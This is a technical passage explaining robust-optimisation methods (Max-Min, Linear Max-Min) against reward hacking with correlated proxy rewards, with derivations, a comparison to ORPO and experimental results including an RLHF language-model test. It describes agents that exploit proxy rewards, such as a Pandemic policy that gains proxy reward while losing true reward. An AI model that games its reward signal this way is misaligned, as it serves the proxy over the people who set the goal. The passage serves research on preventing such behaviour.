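The theory suggests λ = σ√(1−r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. With this λ, the objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Since r is usually unknown, Laidlaw and colleagues tried values of λ from σ down to σ/100, and down to σ/10,000 for a language model. Training without regularisation led to reward hacking in all their environments.

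### The worst reward with a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) turns the same definition into an uncertainty set. Let h(s, a) be the proxy reward, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The set contains every reward function that has mean M, standard deviation V and correlation r with h under that policy.

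We can write any such reward function as

R = M + V [r h + √(1−r²) e]

where the error e has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with h. The adversary controls only e.

Let g = Σ d(s, a) h(s, a), the number of standard deviations by which the agent beats the reference policy on the proxy. The agent's return is M + V [r g + √(1−r²) Σ d(s, a) e(s, a)], so the adversary minimizes the last sum.

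Let ρ = d/d_ref be the ratio of the two policies' visits to a pair. The last sum is then the average of ρe under the reference policy. Because e is uncorrelated with h and has mean 0, the adversary can use only the part of ρ that a linear function of h does not explain. This part is ρ − 1 − gh, and its mean square is χ² − g². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst error is

e = −(ρ − 1 − gh) / √(χ² − g²)

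and the robust return is

M + V [r g − √(1−r²) √(χ² − g²)]

The adversary therefore lowers the reward most for state-action pairs that the agent visits much more often than the reference policy does, unless a high proxy reward explains the extra visits.

Liu and colleagues derive the formula with three Lagrange multipliers, for the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation. The uncertainty set is not convex because the standard deviation must be exactly V. In an appendix, they show that the problem reduces to minimising a linear function on a sphere, where every local minimum is global. Allowing smaller errors, which would fill in the sphere, would not change any policy's robust return.

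The robust return is also concave in d, since √(χ² − g²) is the length of a vector that depends linearly on d. A second-order cone program can therefore find the best policy if the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small. Finding the best policy does not require knowing M or V, because they shift and scale every policy's robust return in the same way.

Unless r = 1, the set excludes the proxy itself, whose correlation with itself is 1. This does little harm because the set's centre, M + Vrh, ranks policies in the same order as the proxy. If the true correlation is higher than the designer assumed, the formula still gives a valid lower bound for any policy with g ≥ 0, since that policy's robust return rises with r. The designer therefore needs only a lower bound on the correlation.

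### What the guarantee adds to ORPO

The reference policy has g = 0 and χ² = 0, so it earns exactly M under every reward in the set. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that, if the true reward lies in the set and the agent visits only pairs the reference policy also visits, then with V = 1

improvement in true return ≥ r g − √(1−r²) √(χ² − g²)

A positive right-hand side rules out reward hacking.

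In the same units, ORPO's objective is g − √(1−r²)√χ². For a policy that beats the reference policy on the proxy, squaring shows that each expression is positive exactly when g² > (1−r²)χ². The two methods therefore certify the same policies as improvements when they use the same r.

The methods can still rank those policies differently. Suppose r = 0.6 and one policy has g = 1 and χ² = 1, while another has g = 1.18 and χ² = 1.44. ORPO scores the second higher, at 0.22 to 0.20, but the first has the better guarantee, at 0.60 to 0.53. The methods also differ when the proxy is poor. The robust penalty's weight relative to the proxy return is √(1−r²)/r, which grows without limit as r approaches 0, whereas ORPO's suggested weight never exceeds σ.

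### What a rectangular hull would do

Suppose the reference policy visits 102 state-action pairs equally often. The standardised proxy is +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half, and r is 0.6.

To build the (s,a)-rectangular hull, we need the lowest reward that any member of the set assigns to each pair. The formula gives this if we apply it to a distribution that puts all its weight on one pair. (The derivation works for any distribution, whether or not a policy can produce it.) For a single pair, χ² = 102 − 1 = 101 and g is +1 or −1, so √(χ² − g²) = 10. The lowest reward is

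M + V (0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 10) = M − 7.4V for a pair with a proxy of +1
M + V (−0.6 − 0.8 × 10) = M − 8.6V for a pair with a proxy of −1

The reference policy splits its visits equally between the two kinds, so its robust return under the hull is M − 8V, although its true return is certain to be M.

No reward function in the original set can give even two pairs their lowest values at once. Because the rewards have a standard deviation of V, their squared deviations from M add up to 102V². A single reward of M − 7.4V contributes 54.76V², which is more than half of this total.

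The hull also removes the protection against reward hacking. Suppose the agent can divide its visits among the 102 pairs as it likes.

| How the agent divides its visits | Robust return, coupled set | Robust return, (s,a)-rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|
| Like the reference policy | M | M − 8V |
| Evenly over all 51 pairs with a proxy of +1 | M + 0.6V | M − 7.4V |
| Evenly over 26 of those pairs | M − 0.51V | M − 7.4V |
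| All on one of those pairs | M − 7.4V | M − 7.4V |

Under the hull, every policy has the same penalty of 8V, so the planner maximises the proxy and ranks using all 51 high-scoring pairs and exploiting only one equally. With the coupled set, the agent must spread its visits evenly over at least 40 of the 51 pairs to guarantee an improvement on the reference policy.

The hull's penalty in this example is 0.8V√(n−2) for n pairs, so it reaches 80V with 10,002 pairs. The s-rectangular hull gives a smaller penalty. If the 102 pairs are two actions in each of 51 states, with one positive and one negative proxy value per state, the reference policy has a robust return of M − 5.66V.

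When the reference policy visits some state-action pairs less often than others, the (s,a)-rectangular hull does affect behaviour, because rarely visited pairs have much lower worst-case rewards and the planner avoids them.

### Pairs the reference policy never visits

The mean, standard deviation and correlation are all computed over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, so they don't limit the reward for a pair it never visits. The adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low. An agent with any chance of reaching such a pair therefore has a robust return of minus infinity, whether or not the uncertainty set is rectangular.

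The penalty is already severe for rare pairs. Suppose the agent spends 1% of its time on a pair that the reference policy visits one time in a million. This pair adds 0.01² / 0.000001 = 100 to χ², which gives a penalty of about 8V when r is 0.6. The method can therefore only produce policies that behave like the reference policy, even if a different policy would be much better.

To compare policies in experiments, Liu and colleagues exclude unvisited state-action pairs from the worst-case score and separately report how often each policy reaches them. In a small problem with a known lowest reward, they can also include these pairs in the score by assigning them that reward.

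### Rewards built from known features

A designer may know which quantities matter but not how much. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider rewards of the form θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …, where the features φ, such as speed and acceleration, are known and the nonnegative weights θ are unknown. The conditions on mean, standard deviation and correlation still apply. The adversary chooses one set of weights for all state-action pairs instead of a separate error for each pair.

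This can make the set very small. With three features, fixing the standard deviation and the correlation leaves the adversary one free dimension, and the condition on the mean may remove it.

To find the worst weights, the method first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal scale under the reference policy. The adversary's problem then separates into one simple problem per feature, and the method sets any negative weight to 0. This last step is flawed because each transformed feature is a mixture of the original ones, so requiring nonnegative weights on the transformed features is not the same as requiring them on the originals.

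The worst weights should also show a designer which parts of the reward are most vulnerable. In a traffic simulation, however, the largest weight was on acceleration during training but on headway (the gap between cars) for almost every policy in the final evaluation.

### Five tests against ORPO

Liu and colleagues tested the methods in five environments with known reward-hacking problems.

- In Traffic, automated cars merge onto a highway. The proxy rewards speed in place of short commutes.
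- In Pandemic, the agent sets lockdown rules. The proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In Glucose, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy measures the cost to the patient, and the true reward measures health risk.
- In Tomato, the agent waters plants on a grid. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a language model answers prompts. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

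They trained the general method, Max-Min, with PPO on the proxy reward, using five random seeds, and compared it mainly with ORPO. Both methods need the ratio ρ, which a neural network estimates by learning to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference policy's. In the original ORPO code, this network received so few updates that its loss in Traffic stayed near 1.4, the same loss it would have if it treated the two policies as identical. A second baseline, ORPO*, trains the network properly. In RLHF, the methods can compute the ratio directly from the probabilities of the answers.

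The first table gives worst-case returns in units of V, with M = 0. They exclude pairs that the reference policy never visits.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

The second gives true rewards in their original units (thousands for Glucose).

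| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, but ORPO earned more true reward in Traffic, Tomato and RLHF. The true-reward comparison favors ORPO because its settings were chosen for the best true reward, which a designer could not observe in practice. In Pandemic, ORPO's policy earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the reference policy, and it was the only policy in the table to do so.

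ORPO* had the best worst-case return in Tomato. Liu and colleagues point out that Max-Min visited unseen pairs less often, about 1 time in 100,000 compared with 3 in 100,000 for ORPO*. However, Max-Min has a better worst-case return than ORPO* only if the reward for those pairs can be more than about 13,500 standard deviations below the mean.

A policy that copied the reference policy would score 0 in the first table, which is better than every result in it. In all five environments, Max-Min therefore fell short of the best value of its own objective, and its guarantee did not rule out reward hacking. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, the policy started as the reference policy, so training lowered its worst-case score. The higher true rewards show that the policies improved on the reference policy for the one true reward tested, but they did not improve on it for every reward in the set.

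The largest figures are also hard to take literally. By the formula, ORPO's score in Pandemic would mean that the agent visits some pairs tens of trillions of times as often as the reference policy does. An evaluation of 20 runs cannot measure such a ratio, so the figure mostly reflects how the neural network extrapolates.

The feature-based method, Linear Max-Min, had positive worst-case returns over its much smaller set, with 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, compared with −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO. These returns were calculated on the assumption that the true reward uses the proxy's features. When the evaluation used the true reward's features instead, Linear Max-Min's worst-case returns fell to −0.12 in Traffic and −0.17 in Pandemic. Linear Max-Min also earned the highest true reward in Pandemic (−9.9) and nearly matched ORPO in Traffic (−675).

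For RLHF, Liu and colleagues added a baseline that averages five small reward models. Its true reward was 16.12, lower than that of either ORPO or Max-Min.

None of these baselines plans against a rectangular set, so the tests do not measure what coupling contributes. In the closest comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues penalised differences in action probabilities instead of differences in occupancy. This penalty acts on each state separately, much like the penalty for an s-rectangular set. In Glucose and Pandemic, it did not improve on the reference policy's true reward. This suggests that considering visits to all states together matters, although the comparison used a single true reward, not a worst case.

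### Choosing the correlation

Max-Min needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one when the true reward is unknown. They trained policies with values from 0.1 to 0.9 and say they kept the policy with the best worst-case return, which in Glucose was the one trained with 0.9. This rule favours high values of r, because assuming a better proxy shrinks the uncertainty set and raises the worst-case return of any policy that beats the reference policy on the proxy.

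The choice mattered a great deal. The next table shows how many of the nine values produced a policy with more true reward than the reference policy. For ORPO, each r was converted to the λ suggested by the theory.

| Environment | Max-Min | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Pandemic | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Glucose | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Tomato | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The conversion gives ORPO only a narrow range of λ, from 0.021 to 0.05 in Tomato. All nine resulting Tomato policies earned a true reward below 1, although ORPO earned 9.10 in the main comparison.

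At r = 0.1, Max-Min did worse than the reference policy in all four environments. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to excessive caution, but the most cautious policy under this objective is the reference policy itself. More likely, training failed when the penalty's weight was about ten times that of the proxy return.

They also tested fixed policies at values of r other than the one used in training. These results can be checked against the formula, because only r changes when the policy is fixed. The Traffic policy trained at r = 0.3 has g = 3.63 and a worst-case return of −268, which together determine what its worst-case returns at the other values of r should be.

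| r in the evaluation | Reported worst case | Worst case from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2,795 | −281 |
| 0.3 | −268 | −268 |
| 0.5 | −82 | −243 |
| 0.9 | −22 | −120 |

The reported values change far more than the formula allows. Unstable estimates of ρ could be the cause, since a few very large ratios can dominate the result. The worst-case figures are therefore better evidence of which policy is safer than of how much safer it is.

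Liu and colleagues also measured average performance over many possible rewards, sampling 1,000 sets of feature weights that met the correlation condition for each r. Max-Min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of r in both Traffic and Pandemic, though Linear Max-Min did best at some values. In Tomato, they used 20 randomly perturbed proxy rewards instead, and Max-Min had the highest average at every r. ORPO* did worse than ORPO in Tomato, so estimating ρ more accurately does not always help.

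A designer who can obtain the true reward for some of the reference policy's visits can estimate r directly. With 100 independent samples and a measured correlation of 0.6, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and the cautious choice is 0.46. Liu and colleagues suggest this approach and also propose minimising the largest regret over all plausible values of r.

### Reward differences that do not affect behaviour

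Some differences between reward functions don't change which policy is best. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) consider one such difference, potential-based shaping, in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

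An adversary that learns from noisy samples can waste updates on reward differences that come only from shaping. To prevent this, the method uses a single representative for all rewards that differ only in this way. If the potential Φ is 0 in the starting state, this substitution doesn't change any policy's robust return.

This replacement can turn a rectangular set into a coupled one. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between two actions whose rewards can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, and both actions lead to the same second state. If the agent then stays there and earns nothing more, always taking the first action guarantees a total reward of only 0.

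One possible representative subtracts the average of the two rewards from both. To keep returns unchanged, the second state's rewards must make up for the amount subtracted. For example, rewards of 0 and 1 become −0.5 and 0.5, and the later rewards are worth 0.5 at the start. This links the rewards in the two states, because the first action's reward can be −0.5 only if the later rewards are worth exactly 0.5 at the start.

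The robust Bellman recursion ignores this link, so it combines a reward of −0.5 for the first action with later rewards of 0 and gives a robust return of −0.5 instead of 0. A planner that removes shaping therefore needs a method for coupled sets even if the original set was rectangular.
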